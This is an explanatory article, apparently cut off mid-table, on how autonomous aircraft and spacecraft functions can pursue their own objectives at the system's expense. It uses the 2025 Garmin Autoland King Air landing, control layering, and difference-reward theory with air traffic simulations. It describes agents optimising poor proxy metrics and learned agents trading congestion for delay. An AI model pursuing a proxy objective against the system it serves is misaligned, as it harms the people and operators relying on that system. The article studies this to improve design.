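# When an Autonomous Agent's Own Objectives Conflict with the System It Serves: Aircraft and Spacecraft

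## Agents, layers and objectives in an aircraft or spacecraft

Many aircraft and spacecraft carry functions that choose actions without waiting for a person. An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading. A flight program on a satellite fires thrusters to correct its orientation. An emergency system in a small aeroplane can pick an airport and land there. Designers give each function an objective, but each function also belongs to a larger system, which may be the whole vehicle, a team of vehicles, or the traffic in the same stretch of sky or orbit. Pursuing the function's objective usually helps the larger system, but when it doesn't, a function that is working correctly can do damage.

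The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the professional society for aerospace engineers in the United States, published the white paper *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* in June 2025. In it, a task force asks how anyone knows that an autonomous agent will act acceptably, meaning in line with both its own objectives and the "collaborative autonomy objectives of the overall system". The difficulty is in checking both. Engineers know a good deal about checking that a control function does its own job, but whether doing that job also serves everything around it is a separate question.

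An *agent* here is any part of a system, however simple, that chooses actions towards an objective. It can be a control function, a flight program, a policy that a computer has learned by trial and error, or a whole vehicle. AIAA defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no outside control, and adds that machine learning is only one way to build it. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) has nearly the same definition but doesn't mention authority. Mentioning it is useful because whoever delegated the authority and set its limits had reasons that may appear nowhere in the agent's program. NASA also counts people and procedures as parts of a system, so the system includes pilots and air traffic controllers as well as computers.

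### A flight over Colorado

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency landing system, Autoland, then engaged automatically. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle southeast of the field and landed safely.

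Meanwhile, a synthetic voice was announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were conscious. A pilot who had just taken off from the same airport heard one of them report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through a mask.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explained afterwards that the crew had deliberately left the system on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure, and could not use only part of the "all-or-nothing" system. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* carries the company's statement that Autoland "performed exactly as expected" and that the reports of incapacitation were incorrect. Both claims are true, because Autoland sent the incapacitation message as its designers intended, even though the crew were not incapacitated.

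Garmin calls this the first use of Autoland from start to finish in an actual emergency. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported no second such use ten months later, so the flight can illustrate a problem but is not evidence of how common the problem is.

### How objectives pass down through the layers

An AIAA task force describes the reasoning inside an autonomous vehicle as three layers and compares them to ranks in an army. The top layer, like a general, selects goals and constraints and has wide freedom to decide. The middle layer, like a lieutenant, turns those goals into paths that each vehicle can follow and reports back on whether the task is feasible. The bottom layer, like a private, follows the path and has very little to decide. The task force calls this one scheme among several, since engineers have not agreed on how to draw the layers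 or exactly where in them an autonomous decision takes place.

Autoland fits the scheme fairly well. Its mission decision is the choice of airport. The magazine Twin & Turbine describes an algorithm that weighs fuel, runway length, weather, terrain, airspace and the presence of a control tower, and ranks the options in 0.8 seconds or less. The planning layer plots a route to the chosen runway that avoids high ground and bad weather, with a holding pattern if the aircraft needs to lose height. Feedback control then moves the aircraft's controls to keep it on that route. AIAA notes that this lowest layer may also enforce safety limits through run-time assurance, a monitor that corrects dangerous commands in flight.

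The speeds differ as well as the ranks. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, which the task force cites for its layers, put slow and flexible decision making at the top and fast, rigid control at the bottom. The planner hands down a trajectory; the controller hands back the tracking error, meaning how far the vehicle has strayed from it. Matni and colleagues also write the whole task as a single problem. Find a control rule u such that, at all times,

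ξ(x, u) ⊨ φ,  ẋ = f(x, u),  x ∈ X,  u ∈ U.

Here x is the state of the vehicle (its position, speed and so on), f describes how the controls affect the motion, X is the set of states within the safety limits, and U is the set of permitted commands. The mission, φ, is written in formal logic and might be, for example, "visit this area, then that one". The first condition is that the record of the journey, ξ, must satisfy φ.

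Matni and colleagues split the problem to make it tractable. They introduce duplicate variables so that each layer can work on its own version of the plan, then relax the requirement that the versions agree exactly. The familiar planning and control algorithms come from trying to keep the resulting errors small. Some gap between the layers is therefore part of the method, not a design flaw.

Their example is a small robot that must pass through a circle in the middle of a square and then go to a corner. The decision layer divides the square into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and the cells that represent the circle cover only part of it. That error is harmless, since a robot inside those cells is also inside the circle. If the cells extended beyond the circle, the decision layer could record a visit when the robot had not entered the circle.

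Real vehicles have many such translations. AIAA notes that designers may describe flight-mode switching in logic and the innermost control loop in differential equations, each with its own assumptions. It lists the failure to spell out these assumptions as a gap in current practice. The reason for an order tends to get lost as the order passes to lower layers. For example, once Autoland has settled on a runway, its feedback control has a path to follow but no representation of the other aircraft waiting to land.

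### Which larger system?

The "overall system" in AIAA's question could be a single vehicle in which several agents share the controls. In the King Air, these agents were Autoland, the ordinary autopilot and two pilots. One designer could in principle decide beforehand which agent gives way to which, but the parts often come from different makers. The King Air's airframe dates from 1984, and the firm Blackhawk installed Autoland in February 2025. AIAA names Autoland as an example of autonomy that developers create separately from the aircraft, which leaves regulators to certify the combination afterwards.

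When one owner runs a team of drones or satellites, however, the owner can say what the team is for and rank that purpose above the survival of any member. AIAA observes that in some military missions, losing an autonomous vehicle is acceptable as long as the mission succeeds, so a drone that always protected itself could be failing its owner. The owner has to give each vehicle an objective whose pursuit also advances the team's objective. Theorists call the degree to which this succeeds factoredness. The task force left swarms outside its scope, but it warned that unintended behaviour by one agent can keep others from reaching a safe outcome.

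Airspace and orbits have many owners who follow shared rules without a single commander, and an agent with a sound objective of its own may fit those rules badly. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice to pilots about the first aircraft with the system, lists the system's limits. Autoland will not change its route on a controller's instruction, and it does not see and avoid other traffic. It may land in the opposite direction to other aircraft, and it remains on the runway after stopping. Accounts differ on whether Autoland works with TCAS, the device that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA notice, which covers three types certified in 2020, describes TCAS as not linked to Autoland. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of air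 traffic controllers, describes the aircraft as able to comply with TCAS advisories.

Near Denver, everyone else made room for the King Air. The controller cleared it to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed and that nobody was sure when it would reopen. Controllers do much the same for a human pilot in distress. This works because aircraft that need such treatment are rare and the people around them can adapt.

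*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vertical alignment, between a subsystem's goals and the higher goals it serves, from horizontal alignment, between the goals of overlapping subsystems. A vehicle or a team needs both. Most problems in shared airspace are failures of horizontal alignment.

### Objectives, requirements and passing the test

An agent's *individual objective* is what its designers built or trained it to achieve, as expressed in its requirements, program or reward. The *system objective* is what the whole system exists to achieve, and it includes the system's safety limits. *Misalignment* occurs when an action that serves the individual objective harms the system objective. An *unacceptable action* is one that breaks a safety limit or defeats the larger system's mission, even if the agent did exactly what its designers wanted.

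A vehicle must respect a *safety limit* throughout its flight, whereas it only has to reach a goal. The standard example of a safety limit is the flight envelope, the range of conditions within which an aircraft can safely fly. The worst loss depends on the system. AIAA suggests that the gravest hazard for a deep-space probe may be losing the data. An uncrewed aircraft that has lost contact can circle and wait for the link to return, but with people on board, circling could use up the fuel and kill them.

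A *requirement* is narrower than an objective. Engineers divide broad goals until each piece is small enough for one agent to be responsible for it. The piece is called a requirement if that agent is software, and an expectation, which the software depends on, if it is a person or something else in the surroundings. Autoland, for example, is required to wait 25 seconds after its first distress call before it starts manoeuvring towards the airport, with the expectation that a controller will use the time to move other aircraft out of the way. According to van Lamsweerde's *Requirements Engineering*, engineers can build the right software only if they first get the requirements right under the right assumptions about the environment. The assumptions in this case are open to doubt because, according to IFATCA, no standard international message exists to announce an autonomous emergency, and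 in many sectors controllers need not, or cannot, listen to the emergency frequency that carries the later calls.

*Verification* checks whether engineers built the system to its requirements. *Validation* checks whether they built the right system for its intended use. An agent can pass verification and fail validation because verification takes the requirements as given. Suppose a requirement reads "on activation, announce pilot incapacitation". Tests can confirm that the agent makes the announcement, but they don't check whether activation always coincides with incapacitation, which it did not over Colorado.

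The weak point is translating what people want into requirements that testers can check. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Checking that directly would mean running unverified cars on the road for a very long time, so engineers instead derive reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system, and verify those. Leahy and colleagues want research into how to verify that this derivation is correct and complete. They also think complete requirements are especially hard to write for autonomous systems, because people expect a human decision maker to do something "reasonable" and have great trouble saying what that means.

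Existing safety processes have a related weakness because, according to AIAA, they rest largely on assessing failures and their effects. The King Air's pressurisation failed but Autoland did not, so an analysis limited to broken parts would give engineers no reason to examine Autoland's radio message.

### Where misalignment comes from

Sometimes the objective is a *poor stand-in* for what the larger system needs. Designers can seldom write down the real aim, so they choose something measurable that usually goes with it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same fault among software agents in organisations, where ruthlessly pursuing a metric that poorly approximates the true goal may not improve the real outcome. Autoland is a mild case. It avoids Class B airports, the category for the busiest American hubs, according to *Emergency Autoland*,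 a page from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA. IFATCA describes a preference for airports away from congested airspace. The system thus uses a fixed category to approximate how much traffic a landing would disturb on a given day. Rocky Mountain Metropolitan passed this filter, but the controller still had to hold off other aircraft there. The only reported harm was delay.

In other cases the objective is sound but the agent is wrong about the situation or the phase of the mission. Autoland is meant to land an aeroplane whose pilots cannot fly it, but the King Air's pilots could. According to the FAA notice, after an automatic emergency descent the system checks for a response from the pilot and takes over only if there is none. Buffalo River's statement does not mention this check, only that the system engaged as designed when the cabin altitude passed the safe level. IFATCA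 cites another case, from September 2024, in which an unidentified object hit a Cirrus jet on approach to Austin, Texas. Preliminary data indicate that Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time, while a pilot was at the controls, and that pilot went on to land the aircraft. Missing information can have the same effect as wrong information. Autoland does not check the notices that announce closed runways, so it could head for a runway that is closed.

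An agent's harmful action can result from wrong information or from its objective. The objective is at fault if the agent would still take the action with correct information and the same objective. Otherwise, the information is at fault.

Neither correction helps with an *unsettled conflict*, in which several sound objectives conflict and no rule determines which takes priority. When a cabin loses pressure at altitude, the aircraft needs to descend quickly for the sake of the people on board, but it also needs to avoid the traffic below. Manufacturers have resolved this differently. IFATCA reports that Dassault's automatic descent turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and levels off at 15,000 feet. Airbus's version holds the selected heading or shifts about three nautical miles to the right of the planned route, depending on the autopilot mode, and aims for 10,000 feet, or higher if terrain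 requires it. The procedure for human pilots in Europe is to turn away from the assigned route before descending; over the North Atlantic, it is to descend midway between two of the organised tracks. The International Civil Aviation Organization has no standard for the automatic systems, and its emergency rules rely on the pilot's judgment and "common sense".

The same conflict arises on runways, because an aircraft landing itself needs an empty runway that other traffic needs to keep using. In simulations for a European research project called SOLO, the German air traffic service DFS tried stopping other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles out, and the Spanish research centre CRIDA suggested 50. The project's advisory board also discussed who is responsible for keeping other aircraft clear of one that has chosen its own path. IFATCA, which sits on the board, calls this the most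 crucial question and reports that the meetings have produced no definitive answer.

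## Theory: when serving a local objective also serves the system

The owner of a team of drones or satellites can choose the members' objectives. From the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed a mathematical theory of how to choose them well, and Adrian Agogino later joined the work. They call a group of agents a *collective* if each agent tries to raise its own reward while a separate score, the *global reward* G, measures the whole group's performance. The designer decides how to calculate each agent's reward, but doesn't dictate its actions, and wants the agents to produce a high G by pursuing their own rewards.

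### What a good reward needs

Tumer and Wolpert write in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that agents must not work at cross-purposes and that each must face a learning problem it can solve. These two requirements usually conflict.

The first requirement is *factoredness*. Let z be the state of the whole system, including every agent's action, and let gᵢ(z) be the reward of agent i. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if, for every agent i,

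gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′)

for all pairs of states z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does. In a factored system, an agent that raises its own reward by changing its action cannot lower G.

A reward may meet this condition in some states and fail it in others, so Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, made it a matter of degree. Take a state z and list the states z′ that agent i could have produced by acting differently. The degree of factoredness is the share of them in which the agent's reward and G move the same way:

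Fᵢ(z) = Σ u[(gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′))] ÷ (number of states z′)

The function u equals 1 when the product in the brackets is positive, which happens when both scores rise or both fall, and 0 otherwise.

The second requirement, *learnability*, is about noise. Agogino and Tumer compare how far an agent's reward moves when only that agent acts differently with how far it moves when only the others do:

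Lᵢ = (change in gᵢ due to agent i) ÷ (change in gᵢ due to all the others)

When the average of this ratio over the alternative states is high, the agent's reward indicates whether its own action was good.

The simplest reward is G itself, given to every agent. It is fully factored by definition, but its learnability gets worse as the team grows, because each agent's effect on G becomes harder to distinguish from the other agents' effects. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng proved that in the worst case, agents that learn from a global reward alone need a number of real-world examples roughly proportional to team size.

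A purely local reward has the opposite problem. It is infinitely learnable because other agents' actions don't affect it, but increasing it can decrease G. Agogino and Tumer studied a problem in which rovers spread out to observe points of interest. G counts only the closest observation of each point, while the local reward counts every observation, so a rover can earn a good reward at a point that another rover is already observing from closer. In part of the state space, this reward agreed with G less often than chance.

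### Deriving the difference reward

Factoredness depends only on how a reward ranks agent i's own options. If the designer subtracts from G some quantity that agent i cannot influence, the ranking stays the same. The designer is therefore free to subtract whatever removes the most noise. An obvious candidate is the score the system would have had without agent i's action, and the result is the *difference reward*:

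Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z₋ᵢ is the state with agent i's action taken out. Suppose agent i alone changes its action and so turns z into z′. The term without agent i is the same before and after, so

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − G(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)] = G(z′) − G(z).

The agent's reward and the global reward change by exactly the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise, because G(z₋ᵢ) contains most of what the other agents contributed.

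Sometimes "without agent i" makes no physical sense. For example, nobody can say how an aircraft would have flown with no flight control function. The designer can then substitute any fixed default action, such as holding the present heading, and the argument still works. Wolpert and colleagues named this version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) added the "aristocrat utility", which compares the agent's action with the average over the actions it might have taken. Under mild approximations, using that average gives the highest learnability of any difference reward, but it is harder to calculate.

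### Ten aircraft and two corridors

Suppose ten aircraft must cross the same region. If n of them take the direct corridor, each of those n arrives n minutes late. The longer corridor never becomes crowded and costs 11 minutes per aircraft. The system objective is a low total delay, so

G = −[n² + 11(10 − n)].

If each aircraft minimises its own delay, all ten take the direct corridor, because the delay there is at most 10 minutes even with all of them in it, compared with 11 on the other route. The total delay is then 100 minutes.

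With difference rewards, each aircraft instead minimises the minutes it adds to the total. In the longer corridor it adds 11. In the direct corridor it adds n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 minutes, which is its own n minutes plus one more for each of the n − 1 others.

| Aircraft going direct | Delay of each direct aircraft | Minutes each direct aircraft adds to the total | Total delay of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
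| 4 | 4 | 7 | 82 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 80 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 80 |
| 7 | 7 | 13 | 82 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 100 |

When seven or more aircraft fly direct, each adds more to the team's total than the 11 minutes it would add in the longer corridor, so it does better by leaving. When four or fewer fly direct, an aircraft in the longer corridor would add at most 9 minutes by going direct, so it switches. The team settles with five or six flying direct, and either number gives the lowest possible total, 80 minutes.

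The original objective, own delay, has a degree of factoredness of 66% when ties are excluded. Each of the other nine aircraft can be in either corridor, which makes 512 arrangements. Going direct always cuts an aircraft's own delay, but it cuts the total delay in only 256 of the arrangements, raises it in 130 and leaves it unchanged in 126. The 130 arrangements in which going direct raises the total are those in which at least six others are already going direct, and aircraft that minimise their own delay always end up there. An objective can therefore be well aligned with the system's on average over all states but poorly aligned in the states that the agents will reach. Agogino and Tumer sampled states that rovers reached by acting at random. They noted that states recorded during learning could give different results, though a preliminary check in the rover problem showed little difference.

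The corridors also show why learnability matters. Suppose three aircraft are flying direct, and a fourth joins them just as one of the three leaves. The total delay is 86 minutes before and after, so the fourth aircraft would learn nothing from its move if it received G. Its difference reward, however, rises from −11 to −5, correctly reflecting the six minutes its move saves when only two others are in the direct corridor.

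Wolpert and colleagues tested all three kinds of reward on a larger problem of the same type. Each week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night's score is highest when six agents come. With the local reward, the agents who attend on a given night split its score equally. These shares add up to G, yet performance got worse as the agents learned. In week 2,000 of a typical run, G was 3.25 with the local reward, 6.01 when every agent received G, and 13.05 with difference rewards. The agents that received G eventually reached the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as the agents with difference rewards.

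### Selfish routing and the price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists came to the same problem through road traffic and data networks. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, asked how much total travel time increases if every user takes the quickest route available, given the congestion others cause. The usual measure is the *price of anarchy*, which Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, trace to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999. It is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, where an equilibrium is an arrangement in which no user can do better by changing alone. For the ten aircraft minimising their own delay, this ratio is 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25.

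The corridors are a small version of an example by the economist Pigou. One unit of traffic, made up of very many tiny users, chooses between a road that always costs 1 and a road that costs x when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Everyone takes the second road, at a total cost of 1. An even split would cost 3/4, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) explains that 4/3 is also the maximum for any network of tiny users if costs rise linearly with traffic. If costs rise more steeply, it can grow without limit.

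Roughgarden also describes Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower. In his example, traffic splits evenly between two routes, and each trip takes 3/2 units of time. Adding an instantaneous link between the midpoints of the routes leads everyone to use the same two congested stretches, and each trip then takes 2 units. A route planner that opens a new shortcut through busy airspace could in principle have the same effect. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, found the paradox among data routers that all use shortest paths. In simulations reported in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, shortest-path routing performed up to 32% worse than routing based on the theory of collectives, even though the shortest-path routers had more information.

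The economists' remedy is to charge each user a toll for the delay it causes others. In Pigou's example, delay plus toll on the second road is 2x, which equals the first road's fixed delay of 1 when half the traffic uses each road. When each user is a tiny share of the traffic, such tolls always make the equilibrium optimal. A user's own delay plus this toll is the difference reward with its sign reversed. Each aircraft in the direct corridor likewise counted its own n minutes plus the n − 1 minutes of delay it caused the others.

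### One agent at a time

The result is weaker for aircraft, which are not tiny users. The proof that D and G move together only covers a change by one agent while the others stay put, so it does not apply when two agents change at once.

Suppose two aircraft produce a G of 10 if both take route A, 12 if both take route B, and 0 if they split up. They start on A. If either aircraft moves to B alone, G falls from 10 to 0 and that aircraft's difference reward falls by the same 10 points. Neither moves, so the pair never gets the 12, even though the rewards are fully factored.

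The loss is small here but can be much larger. One of Roughgarden's examples has three points, u, v and w, and four travellers. Two start at u, one bound for v and the other for w. The third goes from v to w and the fourth from w to v. Each can travel straight to the destination or detour through the remaining point. Links into u add no delay, and every other link delays each traveller by the number of travellers using it. The total delay is 4 if all four go straight and 10 if all four detour. If one of the travellers who started at u then switches to the straight route, the total rises to 11. If one of the others switches instead, it stays at 10. Difference rewards therefore give none of them a reason to switch, although the total is two and a half times the minimum.

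Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, calculated the worst case over all such networks. With discrete users and straight-line costs, the price of anarchy is 2.50 with no toll and 3.00 with the toll that corresponds to the difference reward. The toll guarantees that at least one equilibrium is optimal, but it also allows worse equilibria than selfish users would reach without it. These figures are worst cases, so they do not predict what a given fleet will do. In the two-corridor example, the difference reward removes the whole loss.

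Switching from difference rewards to G would not help, because the two rank each agent's options identically and so give a team the same equilibria. The difference reward only makes it easier for agents to learn to reach an equilibrium.

A designer who worries most about the worst equilibrium can optimise for it directly. Paccagnan and colleagues found tolls that bring the price of anarchy down to 2.012, using only each link's cost function, without knowledge of the network or the users' destinations. Chandan and colleagues extend the method to teams whose designer programs the agents' rewards. Improving the worst case this way means giving up some factoredness. Every fully factored reward has the same equilibria as G, so a rule with a better worst case must sometimes reward an agent for an action that lowers G. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. *Optimal Utility Design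 with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) examines covering problems, where agents spread out to cover as much as possible. It finds that the difference reward, which is an agent's plain marginal contribution, already gives the best worst case for a network with "blind" agents, which choose without information about the others.

Exploration can also help a team that would otherwise stay on the worse route, but the outcome depends on how training starts. If each of the two aircraft tries B one time in ten, both try it together once in a hundred flights. A learner that averages its results will then value B at 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and A at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it stays on A. If both begin by choosing at random, B averages 6 and A averages 5, and they can learn the better route. Tumer and Wolpert suggest combining their rewards with search methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts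 a worse result to escape a poor solution. They report that letting learning agents choose the exploratory moves gave much better solutions in preliminary trials. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 2003) took up the idea.

Other researchers give credit to groups. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the team's reward as a sum of parts, each earned only when a particular subset of agents cooperates. In the two-route example, the whole score belongs to the pair. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) calculates the price of anarchy when up to k agents may change their choices together. If k is the whole team and everyone maximises G, the result is always optimal, but the designer loses the advantage of letting each agent decide separately. The number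 of groups also grows quickly with team size. Ten aircraft can form 1,013 groups of two or more. For a small team, it may be simpler to let the planning layer choose every aircraft's route and leave each aircraft to fly its own.

### When G is wrong

Factoredness measures how well an agent's objective agrees with G, so it does not protect against a badly chosen G. If G is the wrong score, a team that is well aligned with it will only pursue that score more efficiently.

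Even in the corridor example, the choice of G is debatable. When all ten aircraft go direct, each is 10 minutes late. At the optimum, the five that go direct are 5 minutes late and the other five are 11 minutes late. If one airline owns all ten, this is a clear gain. If the aircraft belong to competitors, somebody has to decide which ones take the longer corridor, and minimizing total delay doesn't settle that. The best result in the bar problem is even more uneven, with six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 crowded into the seventh.

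Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, acknowledge that their system objective G, a weighted sum of delay and congestion, leaves out fairness between airlines. They also varied the weights. With all the weight on congestion, every method they tried found the same perfect solution under G, which was to block all traffic. That plan is unusable, but testing extreme weights is an easy way to find out what an objective leaves out.

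A weighted sum allows a large enough gain in one term to make up for a violation in another, so safety limits need particular care. Tumer and Agogino's penalty grows exponentially once a sector of airspace holds more aircraft than its official capacity, which strongly discourages overloads but does not rule them out. They left the minimum distance between aircraft out of the learning problem. Their agents could ask for wider spacing, but aircraft kept a safe distance whatever the agents chose. Keeping a limit outside the reward is the better choice when no reduction in delay could justify breaking it.

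Whether an agent counts as aligned also depends on what the designer includes in the system. If the G for an emergency landing counted only the people on board, Autoland's choice of runway near Denver could score as fully aligned no matter how many other aircraft it delayed.

### When nobody can compute "without i"

G(z) describes what happened, but G(z₋ᵢ) depends on how the traffic would have moved without one of the aircraft, which nobody can observe after a real flight. In simulation, the direct method is to rerun everything with that agent removed, so calculating the reward for all n agents takes n + 1 runs instead of one. An agent that calculates its own difference reward may also need information it doesn't have. Agogino and Tumer point out that each rover would have to know where all the others are.

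Wolpert and colleagues avoid the extra runs by taking the history of what happened, replacing everything that agent i affected with a fixed value, and scoring the result. The edited history need not be physically possible, but the designer must know which parts of the original agent i affected. That was easy in the bar problem because the agents barely influenced one another. It is much harder when one vehicle's move sets off a chain of reactions. Wolpert's *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* extends the framework to systems in which each state depends on the one before, again without re-running them from a different start.

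An agent can also estimate the missing term from experience. Tumer and Agogino's method suits a G with two stages, where the agents' actions add up to some quantity, such as the number of aircraft in a sector, and a known formula turns that quantity into a score. Write f for the quantity, G_f for the formula and cᵢ for agent i's default action. Then

Dᵢ ≈ G_f(f) − G_f(f − E[f | zᵢ] + E[f | cᵢ]),

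where E[f | zᵢ] is the average of f over past occasions when agent i took its present action, and E[f | cᵢ] is the same average for the default. In the corridor example, an aircraft might notice that on average six aircraft go direct when it does and five when it doesn't. It subtracts one from today's count and applies the delay formula. The estimate relies on contributions that add up and on agents that choose without seeing one another's choices. When it works it saves a great deal of computation, and in Tumer and Agogino (2009), in *Multiagent Learning for Black Box System Reward Functions*, such estimates beat a shared global reward by 44% on problems that included air traffic flow.

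Many newer methods leave the team's reward unchanged and work out each agent's contribution inside the learning algorithm. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) cites the example of COMA, which compares an agent's action with a counterfactual baseline, and describes difference rewards as a complementary approach.

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that act in a fixed order and see what earlier agents did. Removing one agent's action then changes what later agents would have done, so the older estimate no longer applies. The method instead compares the team reward expected just after agent k acts with the reward expected just before, letting later agents react in both cases. It uses one regression over a batch of recorded runs to estimate how much each agent's action adds to the team reward. The method then samples how later agents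 would have responded, without running the environment again. In a test problem with 16 agents, the error in each agent's credit was one-thirtieth of the error from giving every agent the same team reward.

The basic version of this method assumes that the agents' contributions add up, which fails in the two-route example. If each aircraft's route had its own separate value, the scores for "both A" and "both B" would have the same sum as the scores for the two ways of splitting up, but the first pair sums to 22 and the second to 0. Deshmukh and colleagues handle such cases by adding terms for pairs of agents, which also need no extra runs. Their analysis ignores any change in the surroundings between one agent's action and the next, a simplification that suits a chain of language models better than aircraft in motion.

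## Simulation experiments with learning agents

Experiments with these rewards on air traffic began in 2007, when Tumer and Agogino tried them in FACET, a NASA simulator that projects flight plans forward in time and counts the aircraft in each sector of American airspace. They placed the agents at fixes, the points on the map that flight plans run through. Making each aircraft an agent would have made learning far too slow, because more than 40,000 aircraft fly over the United States on a typical day. Each agent sets how many miles apart aircraft must stay as they approach its fix. Wider spacing relieves congestion beyond the fix but delays the aircraft approaching it.

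The system score G is again the sum of a delay penalty and a congestion penalty. The delay penalty counts the aircraft still in a sector after a set time, weighted by how late they are. To learn, an agent keeps a table of how well each spacing has worked and updates it after every simulated run. It picks a spacing at random a quarter of the time and otherwise picks the one that has worked best.

In the harder of two test problems, 300 aircraft flew through two congested areas. Agents received G, the difference reward, or an estimate of the difference reward. The baseline was Monte Carlo estimation, which tries random settings and keeps the best, and which Tumer and Agogino describe as a current industry approach. Scores closer to zero are better. With 20 agents and equal weight on delay and congestion, the average scores over 30 trials were as follows:

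| Method | Simulator runs | G |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 2,100 | −639.0 |
| Global reward | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Difference reward | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Estimated difference reward (better of two versions) | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Difference reward, longer training | 44,100 | −219.9 |

With 20 agents, the exact difference reward takes 21 simulator runs per round, so 2,100 runs allow only 100 rounds of learning. The estimate allows 2,100 rounds with the same number of runs and performs better. With 21 times as many runs, the exact version performs slightly better than the estimate.

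Tumer and Agogino report that congestion overall was up to 45% lower than under the global reward and up to 67% lower than under Monte Carlo estimation. The experiment did not include human traffic managers, so the 67% is an improvement over random search, not over current control rooms.

In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino (2008) let the agents also hold departures on the ground and reroute aircraft. Agents with personalised rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with agents that received the global reward, and by up to 85% compared with Monte Carlo estimation.

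### Taking the capacity limit out of the reward

In *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem* (2013), Curran, Agogino and Tumer simulated 35,844 aircraft as agents over a 14-hour window, each choosing to wait between 0 and 10 minutes before take-off. They write that learning algorithms "will not sacrifice delay to optimize congestion".

Their remedy was to have a separate scheduler, rather than the agents, enforce the sectors' capacity limits. The scheduler checks every flight plan against the capacity of every sector on its route and holds the aircraft on the ground, one minute at a time, until the plan breaks no limit. Congestion is then zero whatever the agents choose, so G only has to measure total delay. The agents receive their rewards after the scheduler has finished, so the rewards reflect any extra delay caused by a bad choice of departure time. This combination did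 up to 30% better than the scheduler alone, which Curran and colleagues equate to hundreds of hours of delay saved in a day.

Calculating the difference rewards took a lot of computing time, because each one meant removing one aircraft and rescheduling all the others. To make the problem small enough to compute, Curran and colleagues grouped aircraft that use the same sectors and calculated each reward within its group, which was up to 1,000 times faster. But the groups overlapped, so an aircraft's reward missed some of the delay it caused outside its own group, which made the rewards less factored. A few large groups performed better than many small ones.

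### Two fleets with private policies

Curran and colleagues could design one set of rewards for the whole airspace, but rival delivery companies will probably each train their own drones and keep the resulting software private. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation over Frisco, a Dallas suburb. Two fleets of ten drones fly routes that merge at two points and cross at a third. A drone can speed up, slow down or hold its speed, but it cannot turn away or climb.

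Each drone receives an individual reward. It loses 1 point for a near mid-air collision, defined here as coming within 100 metres of another drone, and up to 0.1 points per time step for being within 500 metres of one. It gains 0.1 points for reaching its destination and loses small amounts for time, changing speed and flying near its speed limits. There is no penalty for delaying other drones. Drones in the same fleet share one policy and pool their experience, while the two fleets train independently.

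Sharifi and colleagues compared the learned policies with a rule-based policy similar to conventional air traffic decisions. In half of the comparisons below, only fleet A had the faster drones with longer sensor range, and in the other half, both fleets had them.

| Drones | Policies (A + B) | Near collisions per run | Mission time, A / B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster | Rules + rules | 0.77 | 5.88 / 7.13 |
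| A faster | Learned + learned | 0.22 | 7.23 / 8.94 |
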